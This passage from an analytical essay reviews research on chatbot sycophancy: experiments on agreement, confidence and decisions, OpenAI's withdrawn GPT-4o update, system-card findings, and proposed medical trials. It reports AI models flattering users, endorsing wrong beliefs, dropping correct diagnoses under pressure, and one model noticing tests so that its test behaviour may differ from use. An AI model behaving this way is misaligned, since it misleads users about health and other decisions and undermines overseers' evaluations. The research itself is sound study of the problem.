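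Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans," which is a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the rates for each model in the first version of the paper. On general requests, people endorsed the user in 39.1% of the answers that took a clear side, and the models did so in 77.2% to 94.3%. The models' average works out at 87.4%, which is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than double it. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero because the researchers had picked only posts where people had judged the user to be in the wrong. On the harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%, with no human answers for comparison. The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

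These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up more than half of every model's replies to the general requests. Across all replies, people endorsed the user in 12% and criticized the user in 19%, while GPT-4o endorsed the user in 19% and criticized the user in 2%. Much of GPT-4o's apparent tendency to agree therefore comes from how rarely it criticized the user.

Nearly all the human answers came from Reddit, and Maier and colleagues object that people there tend to be argumentative. In their donation experiment, they gave human and AI advisors similar instructions. The AI affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisors did so in 47%, so the gap was still large in a fairer comparison.

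Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post and that other users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants spent eight rounds talking with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was, on a seven-point scale, among people who got the agreeable reply or model.

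| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these ratings. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

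The study's weak point is that the live chat compared a supportive model with a critical one, which the researchers told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The reported figures imply that participants' average rating for feeling in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the supportive model and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If people who talked to nobody would also have averaged 5.2, the critical model caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

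The supporter was the more realistic of the two, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed the user about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations. The experiment is good evidence that people would apologize more if chatbots were much more critical than they were in 2025. It is weaker evidence that those chatbots made people less apologetic than they would have been without them. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chat, so we can't tell how many participants owed anyone an apology.

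### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a perfectly rational user can be misled if she doesn't realize that the model has chosen its evidence to suit her.

Suppose a user thinks a strain and a clot are equally likely, and tells the chatbot it is a strain. A sycophantic chatbot then offers evidence typical of strains, whereas an impartial one would offer evidence typical of whatever is actually wrong with her. She treats each piece of evidence as independent support and becomes more confident that she has a strain, although the sycophantic chatbot would have offered the same evidence if she had a clot. If she had said it was a clot, she would have become more confident of a clot instead. Across many such users, the share who favor each diagnosis does not change, but each user becomes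 more confident.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to guess it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "going up by two." In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and confidence, saw another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and guessed again.

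| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one instructed to confirm every guess. Random sequences worked best. Most people who saw them still didn't find the rule, but they did learn that their first guess was wrong. A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking, with no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery did no more visible damage than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

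The fivefold gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large enough to take seriously, although the researchers had not planned that comparison and more people dropped out of the random group. No group worked without a chatbot. The puzzle also leaves users unusually dependent on the chatbot, which supplies all the evidence after the first three numbers, whereas a patient can notice that her leg is getting worse whatever evidence the chatbot offers.

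Longer conversations could do more damage. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds about a claim that was either true or false. In each round, the user stated an opinion, the chatbot looked at two facts and mentioned one, and the user updated her belief by the rules of probability. Each fact had a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In some rounds, the chatbot was sycophantic and chose or invented whichever fact best supported the opinion the user had just stated. The researchers counted a conversation as a disaster if the user became 99% sure of the falsehood.

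This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but when the chatbot was always sycophantic, it happened to half of the users who suspected nothing. The reason was that they tended to settle on whichever opinion they stated first.

A ban on inventing facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. A single fact favors the false claim 40% of the time, but at least one of two facts does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot choosing between two facts can therefore support a mistaken user in nearly two-thirds of rounds while saying only true things. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds that her belief is true by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she passes 99% once supporting facts outnumber opposing ones by 12.

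Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. These users went wrong much less often, especially with a very sycophantic chatbot, because they soon recognized the sycophancy. They were still somewhat more likely to go wrong than with an impartial chatbot. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot stated only true facts but was biased in which ones it chose.

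The simulations show that a user can end up badly wrong without being lazy or gullible. They don't show how often this happens, because the simulated users learned from no one but the chatbot for 100 rounds. Someone with a swollen calf can also ask a partner, search online and check the calf again.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Experiments on political attitudes give a first hint that ordinary chatbots may be less harmful than these arguments suggest. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about four polarized issues. Batista and Griffiths report that talking to a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study.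 Only models instructed to be more agreeable or more critical sometimes shifted them.

In their own experiment, from March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann used 30 decisions that earlier researchers had assembled from economics and neighboring fields. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, working out a tax bill, and choosing how much of three dollars to give to a stranger. Most tasks paid real money depending on the choice. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten of the 30 decisions.

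For each task, participants read the description and said which way they were leaning, for instance toward giving the stranger a lot or a little. The computer then randomly assigned them to decide at once, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk first to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. There were about 10,000 conversations, which lasted about three minutes each and opened with a message telling the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

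To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and used another model to record which arguments came up. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. On average, 62% of its arguments were on the participant's side. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized.

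People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot, though they should have ended up further apart if this slant had swayed them. Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of choices in a task. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and each group moved toward the other by about the same amount.

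The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant. It widened with marginal significance in only one task, on what people would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral tasks did not differ significantly from the rest, nor did tasks without a correct answer.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning, and 77% of its arguments were on the participant's side. With this chatbot, the gap between participants shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. More sycophancy thus cancelled most of the effect of talking to a chatbot, but it did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

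Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% predicted that it would make people's choices diverge, and only 10.0% expected choices to converge as much as they did. The question's focus on sycophancy may have made the forecasts more pessimistic.

People's choices can converge without getting better. A chatbot that merely confused people could also produce convergence, by making their choices depend less on where they began. The researchers checked for this and found evidence against it. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when it had mentioned a number near that answer. They also converged more when it had raised more facts and more opposing arguments,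 but not when the chat had simply been longer. The conversations differed in many ways, so these comparisons suggest a cause without proving it. For tasks that depend on taste or values, nobody can say whether the choices improved.

### Allowing for an expected slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a model in which users know roughly how sycophantic chatbots are and allow for it. In the same way, people with a friend who likes everything they cook learn little when the friend says "delicious" but something when the friend says "quite nice."

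In a made-up example, two runners have each strained a calf. One thinks she should rest for four days, and the other thinks twelve. The chatbot's honest estimate is eight days for both, but it shifts its answer two days toward each user, so it tells the first six and the second ten. If both expect a two-day shift, they undo it and arrive at eight. Suppose each then settles halfway between that figure and their first estimate. The first row of the table gives their estimates before the chat, and the other rows give their final estimates under different assumptions.

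| | First runner | Second runner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 4 days | 12 days | 8 days |
| Chatbot shifts by 2, runners expect 2 | 6 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| Chatbot shifts by 4, runners expect 2 | 5 days | 11 days | 6 days |
| Chatbot shifts by 2, runners expect 0 | 5 days | 11 days | 6 days |

In the second row, the gap is exactly the same as with an honest chatbot. The third row is for the more sycophantic chatbot, which slanted its advice more than people were used to. The fourth row is for naive users, who take the advice at face value.

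More generally, let *x* be the first runner's own estimate and *z* the chatbot's honest one, which is higher. If the chatbot shifts by *b*, she expects a shift of *e*, and she gives the corrected advice a weight of *w*, her final estimate is

*x* + *w*(*z* − *x* − *b* + *e*).

She moves toward the chatbot's honest estimate as long as the unexpected part of the shift, *b* − *e*, is smaller than the distance between *x* and *z*.

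The formula also shows a weakness in the explanation. Even the naive runners ended up closer together, because a chatbot that moves only part of the way toward each user still gives an answer that differs from what the user believed. It would push naive runners apart only if it recommended fewer than four days to the first and more than twelve to the second. Choices would therefore converge with or without discounting, so convergence is little evidence that people discount.

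Better evidence comes from differences between participants. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as we would expect if they had learned to allow for its slant. But frequent users probably differ from others in other ways too, and may just get more useful information out of a chatbot.

The runners' chatbot has an honest estimate, and its answers always convey some of it. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a fully sycophantic chatbot offers only support, which the user mistakes for new evidence each time. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these two, and they may behave more like the fully sycophantic one when they have little information about the question or the conversation goes on for weeks.

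The two papers also measure different things. Chandra and colleagues count people who end up nearly certain of a falsehood, while Conlon and Schwardmann compare averages. If one user in a thousand spiralled into a false belief and the rest learned something useful, choices would still converge on average. An experiment with three-minute conversations could not have detected that one user's spiral.

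### Whether the market will make chatbots more agreeable

To compare the two models in their experiment with other chatbots, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading ones as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters were less slanted than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic one. The slant had shown no clear trend since 2024.

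Companies might still make models more agreeable if customers wanted it. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task, a choice that took effect for a few of them. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

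Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their live chat, people trusted the agreeable model more, rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to return to it. But the comparison was with a model that condemned them. People may well prefer support to condemnation without wanting more support than ordinary chatbots already give.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether people seek advice where it is most likely to mislead them. Participants were more interested in talking to a chatbot about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less interested for tasks that were moral or depended on what others would do. The chatbot brought choices closer together at least as much in the tasks for which people wanted it as in the others.

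### Advice that people liked and did not follow

Maier and colleagues provide a second comparison with people who received no advice. In their donation experiment, participants split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI, ChatGPT-5.5, to the human advisors, though they saw it as more sycophantic. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

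This result does not rule out an effect. Calculated from the published test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more with AI advice. The AI is therefore unlikely to have increased donations by much, but it might have cut them by a third. The average might also have stayed the same if the AI encouraged generous people to give more and stingy people to give less.

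When the researchers asked the model how it would split the prize, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Its advice had shifted a long way toward what the users had in mind, which left little room for it to change their minds.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments disagree less once we line up what each compared.

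| Study | Agreeable model compared with | What people reported or did | Effect of the agreeable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A model that condemned the user | Judged their own conduct, stated intentions | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Batista and Griffiths | A chatbot that showed random examples | Guessed a rule | Fewer right guesses, more confidence |
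| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Made choices, mostly for money | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A less agreeable model | Made choices, mostly for money | Choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| Maier and colleagues | No chat | Divided a possible prize | No clear difference in average donations |

The comparison group probably explains the most about why the results differ. In the fourth row, Conlon and Schwardmann, like Cheng and colleagues, compare a more agreeable model with a less agreeable one, and also find that agreement keeps people closer to where they started. The apparently reassuring result, in the row above, comes from a comparison with no conversation at all. A sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a frank one and still better than nothing, because it gives some information along with the flattery. The comparison between models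 is more relevant to a company deciding how to train its next model, and the comparison with no chat is more relevant to a person deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all.

Beliefs and intentions may also change more easily than choices. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants to see whether they apologized, and it is easy to say that one ought to apologize. The letters are the closest measure of behavior, but participants wrote them as part of the study.

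A third difference is subject matter. Few people's self-respect depends much on a tax calculation, and participants had first seen each of the 30 tasks only minutes earlier, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a sister has a side to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved. The results from their moral tasks show no sign of this, but those tasks dealt with matters such as sharing money or valuing a carbon offset, and none involved judging whether the participant had behaved badly.

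### A trial with medical decisions

None of these experiments tested a medical decision. The closest was one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, in which participants, none of whom were ill, said how much society should pay to cure a disease in 100 people.

Medical questions resemble the 30 tasks in that many have a right answer and the chatbot often has information the user lacks, so even slanted advice could help. In other ways they are closer to the quarrels. The woman with the sore calf bases her theory on her own experience and would like it to be true. In the medical tests of sycophancy, models also often gave up a correct diagnosis under pressure, and when that happens, the useful part of the advice may be lost.

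A chatbot could bring the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together and still leave more of them untreated. Suppose 100 people have a clot, and 60 lean toward calling a doctor while 40 lean toward waiting. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would call without a chatbot, that makes 54 + 8 = 62 calls. If a chatbot changed those rates to 80% and 30%, there would be 48 + 12 = 60 calls, so two more people would have an untreated clot. A medical trial therefore has to count right decisions separately for people who began with the right inclination and those who began with the wrong one.

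Such a trial could recruit people with a new symptom who have not yet decided whether to seek care. They would describe the symptom and say whether they were leaning towards seeking care. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups. One would decide without help, one would read a standard page of health information, one would talk to an ordinary chatbot, and one would talk to the same chatbot with instructions to state its honest assessment before responding to the user's theory. Comparing the chatbot groups with the group that read the page would show how much of any benefit comes from information that people could get without a conversation. Comparing the two chatbot groups would isolate any harm from agreeableness.

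The main outcome should be what people do in the following days, such as whether they book an appointment, not what they say they intend to do. Clinicians who don't know each person's group would judge what the right decision was. For safety, a nurse would read every description at the start and remove anyone who needed urgent care. This would exclude cases like the suspected clot, so researchers would have to study those with written descriptions and actors.

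The trial would have to be large. Each group needs about 1,500 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 55% in the share who decide correctly. People who start out leaning the wrong way are of most interest, since a sycophantic chatbot would leave them there. If they make up 40% of the participants, detecting the same drop among them takes about 3,800 people in each group, or more than 15,000 in all.

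## Whether users prefer a model that agrees with them

If people like a chatbot more when it agrees with them, a company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose customers to a more agreeable competitor. If people instead prefer accurate advice and can recognize it, competition should make chatbots less sycophantic over time. The evidence is hard to interpret because people can like a chatbot without trusting it, returning to it or relying on it. The woman with the sore calf might enjoy hearing that her theory makes sense, trust the chatbot a little less for saying so, and still ask it about her next symptom.

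### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

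To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flattering wrong reply scores 3 points below an honest one on the existing signals, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still wins by 0.6 points with any two of the changes, but loses by 0.6 with all three. A company that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. In such tests the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how people use ChatGPT. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company's checks before release didn't include a test for it. OpenAI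 released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

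The episode is good evidence that a more sycophantic model can pass checks based on short-term user approval, and that such checks may favor it. It is weaker evidence that users like sycophancy itself. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the preference, and people in the A/B test may have liked other parts of the update, such as the fresher data. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the model.

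### How developers test for sycophancy now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its checks before release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under another name. One hallucination test uses cases that users had flagged, which is a poor way to find sycophantic errors, since people seldom complain about a wrong answer they agree with. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of a related problem, emotional reliance among users under 18.

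Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both is sensible because a developer could otherwise lower a model's sycophancy score by making it unpleasant. Despite this improvement, Sonnet 5 still adopted most of the users' suggestions in the test by Shapira and colleagues. It also mentions more often than earlier models that it may be taking a test, so its behavior in tests may be a less reliable guide to its behavior with users.

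### Ratings of a franker assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four assistants that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their hidden instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" one was told to support the user and disagree very gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" one was told to agree even if that made its answers less accurate. The baseline had no such instructions.

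In the first of two studies, 200 Americans each discussed three proposals with one of the assistants. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants gave their opinion and said how confident they were in it before and after each discussion, and rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table combines these results with tests of the assistants on factual questions. The two rows of ratings show differences from the baseline, calculated from the published comparisons with the objective assistant.

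| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without pushback | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy after repeated pushback (different questions) | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Users' rating for respect | −0.78 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Users' rating for satisfaction | −0.64 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Discussions after which the user's opinion changed | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
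| Discussions after which the user's opinion was stronger | 19% | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Discussions after which the user was less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |

People found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They also trusted it less than the baseline, with an average of 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. But they did not rate the sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures, and the average satisfaction ratings for those assistants were slightly lower. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could have been too small to detect a difference of one or two tenths of a point.

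The baseline may already have been so agreeable that the extra instructions could add little. When a user said they liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons with a clear result, compared with 90% for the hard-sycophantic assistant and 65% for the objective one.

The assistants did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion. The objective assistant moved people about 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the proposals than the baseline did. Some people had opposed the proposals from the start, so this shift was not necessarily away from their own view. The odds of losing confidence were about five times higher with the objective assistant than with the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), but the overall test across all four assistants narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.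 On average, people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no measurable difference between assistants.

It would be useful for a medical chatbot to make people doubt their own wrong diagnoses. But nobody can tell whether the people who lost confidence in a four-day workweek judged it better afterward.

In the second study, another 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbors, then revised them after getting feedback from one of the assistants. Those with the objective assistant added 15 words on average, compared with seven to nine for the others. An AI grader, which did not know which assistant each person had used, found similar improvements in all four groups, between 0.24 and 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Frank feedback apparently led people to write more without making their emails noticeably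 better than those of the other groups. For an easy task like this, users lose little by preferring a pleasant assistant.

Naveed and Fain call the difference between the accuracy tests and the ratings an accuracy-approval gap. They acknowledge that they measured the two in different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Their instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as their willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective assistant's manner rather than its opinions, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

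### When training for warmth costs accuracy

A company might hope to please users with a friendlier tone without changing the content of the answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Small.

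The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase in its results is 7.4. The team's online summary includes a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models' answers call the idea a hoax, whereas a warm model's answer called coughing "an interesting response."

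The difference depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical models, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. But people who are frightened or miserable about a symptom often have a theory about it, and the warm models did especially badly with messages that expressed both the distress and the theory.

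The researchers checked several other explanations for the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average difference from 7.4 points to 7.0. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. So the extra errors probably come from the warmth, not the additional training itself. Instructing a model to be warm instead of training it had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

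The study by Ibrahim and colleagues had no human participants apart from those who checked the ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have liked the warm models more or believed their mistakes. It also doesn't prove that warmth must reduce accuracy, because the models were trained only on the rewritten replies, whereas commercial developers can reward warmth and accuracy together. In experiments by Isley and colleagues, models that reached a verdict before softening the wording hardly became more deferential, which suggests one solution. But the result from Ibrahim and colleagues shows that a developer who adds warmth because users like it can add sycophancy by accident, and that standard knowledge tests may not reveal it.

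### Warmth and the decision to check

A warm tone would do less harm if people checked the answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half of the participants saw neutrally worded answers. The rest saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and an opening that called the question "amazing." Everyone could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

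Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm, so someone with an even chance of agreeing would now agree about two times in three. The estimate for right answers was almost the same (a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.1) but just missed significance, and Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong. The similar estimates suggest that warmth made people accept more answers of both kinds, without making them better or worse at telling the two apart. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, as we would expect if the chatbot was right half the time.

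The study found no significant effect of warmth on checking, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such pages. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, although they treat it as an attitude people brought with them. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found half of them wrong would have good reason to report less trust, so checking may have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading people to check.

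The participants seem to have been mostly unaware of the warmth. Only seven mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a bad sign. A survey about what people want from a chatbot would miss this kind of influence.

### Four things to measure

A satisfaction rating or a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, and people usually give it before they can find out whether the reply was right. Trust ratings are closer to a judgment of accuracy, but people can base them on tone too. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants gave lower satisfaction and trust ratings to the assistant that best resisted false claims.

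Companies care most about whether users come back, and there is less evidence on that. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to an agreeable model than to one that condemned them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were no more willing to reuse a more sycophantic chatbot than an ordinary one. Both studies asked people just after a short conversation, and their answers may not predict what they would do later. For example, someone might praise a chatbot and then forget about it, or find it irritating but use it every day because its answers are good.

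People can also rely on a model without liking it. The objective assistant was the least popular of the four, but people changed their opinion about as often after talking to it as after talking to the others. By contrast, Yazan and colleagues found that warmth affected which answers people accepted, although hardly anyone gave it as a reason. The woman with the sore calf might give a blunt chatbot one star and still follow its advice to see a doctor, so a conversation that was good for her health would count as a failure in the company's ratings.

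### What competition would reward

The ratings in Naveed and Fain's study help reconcile the two claims about what users want. People rated an assistant lower when it was franker than usual, and no higher when it was more agreeable than usual. If this holds more widely, satisfaction is highest around the current level of sycophancy, and competition would discourage companies from making their models much more sycophantic, but also from making them less so. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the slant of models has shown no clear trend since 2024.

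This result is still a concern because the current level of sycophancy already causes errors. In the medical tests described earlier, even the free chatbots of 2026 lost accuracy when a patient insisted on a plausible wrong diagnosis. Removing this weakness might lower a company's ratings.

Accuracy could still win customers if they noticed it, but in medicine they often don't. In a hypothetical example, a friendlier chatbot gives 100 more wrong answers per 1,000 users than its competitor, and only 10 of the 100 affected users find out. If those 10 leave and the friendly tone attracts 20 others, the chatbot gains customers while giving worse advice. The same problem arises wherever everyone notices the tone and few people notice the errors. In programming, where bad code soon fails, a model that agrees with mistaken users should lose more customers to competitors than it would in medicine.

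Average preferences also matter less if users can choose a chatbot's personality. In 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that a single default can't suit everyone. If most people prefer a moderately frank chatbot and a tenth want one that always agrees, a company has little reason to satisfy that tenth unless it can offer them a separate version without annoying everyone else. The people who choose the agreeable version might be those who most need to hear another view.

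Users want more from a chatbot than agreement, which gives some reason for optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November were negative, and complains that the model often fails to work out what the user wanted. He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with." A model can become nicer to work with by understanding requests better, explaining itself more clearly or disagreeing more tactfully, but also by disagreeing less, and a satisfaction score doesn't show which of these happened.

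### Linking long-term use to decisions

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow people for months and record which chatbot they kept using and whether it had helped them decide correctly. Companies already have much of the data on use but rarely learn how a user's medical problem turned out, while doctors and hospitals may know the diagnosis but not what the chatbot said.

A company could randomly give some consenting users a franker version for six months and leave others with the ordinary one, so that nobody would get a more sycophantic chatbot than they have now. The franker version would have to be just as polite, to separate the effect of frankness from that of tone. About a month after each conversation about a new symptom, researchers would ask what the person had done and what the problem turned out to be, and check medical records where they had permission. They would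 also have to contact people who never saw a doctor, because if the franker chatbot sent more people to the doctor, records alone would cover different kinds of cases in the two groups.

ChatGPT has enough users for such a trial. Inviting one in 500 of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week would reach 600,000 people. If one in 20 of these agreed and a third of those had a suitable symptom during the trial, each version would have about 5,000 people, more than the roughly 3,800 per group calculated earlier.

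The company would compare ratings in the first week with use after six months, and ask people whether they had moved to a competitor, since it can't tell from its own records. If people rated the franker version lower at first but used it just as much later, and made better decisions with it, short-term ratings would be the main obstacle to franker chatbots, and companies could safely give them less weight. If people left it even though it had helped them, competition would favor sycophancy. The most informative group would be users whom the ordinary chatbot had wrongly reassured, because their later use would show whether people stop using a chatbot once they learn that its reassurance was wrong.

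## What helps users accept right answers and reject wrong ones

A franker chatbot is one possible remedy, but each of the four views suggests its own. If users accept too much, designers should warn them. If users reject too much good advice, the model should give them better reasons. If the model gives in to users, its developers should train it to resist. If users' confidence is a good guide, they mainly need help judging how sure to be.

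Most of these remedies can make users accept more or less advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. A remedy clearly helps only if it makes users both accept correct advice more often and reject wrong advice more often. If one rate rises and the other falls, the outcome depends on how often the model is right and how much harm each kind of error does.

### A warning that costs more than it saves

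In the earlier example of 100 questions, the user and the model are both right on 40, only the model is right on 40, and only the user is right on 10. A user with an uptake of 75% and a resistance of 40% scores 74. The table compares putting the same warning, "This answer may be wrong," above every reply with showing a warning only on doubtful answers. All the numbers are invented.

| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning on doubtful answers |
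|---|---|---|---|
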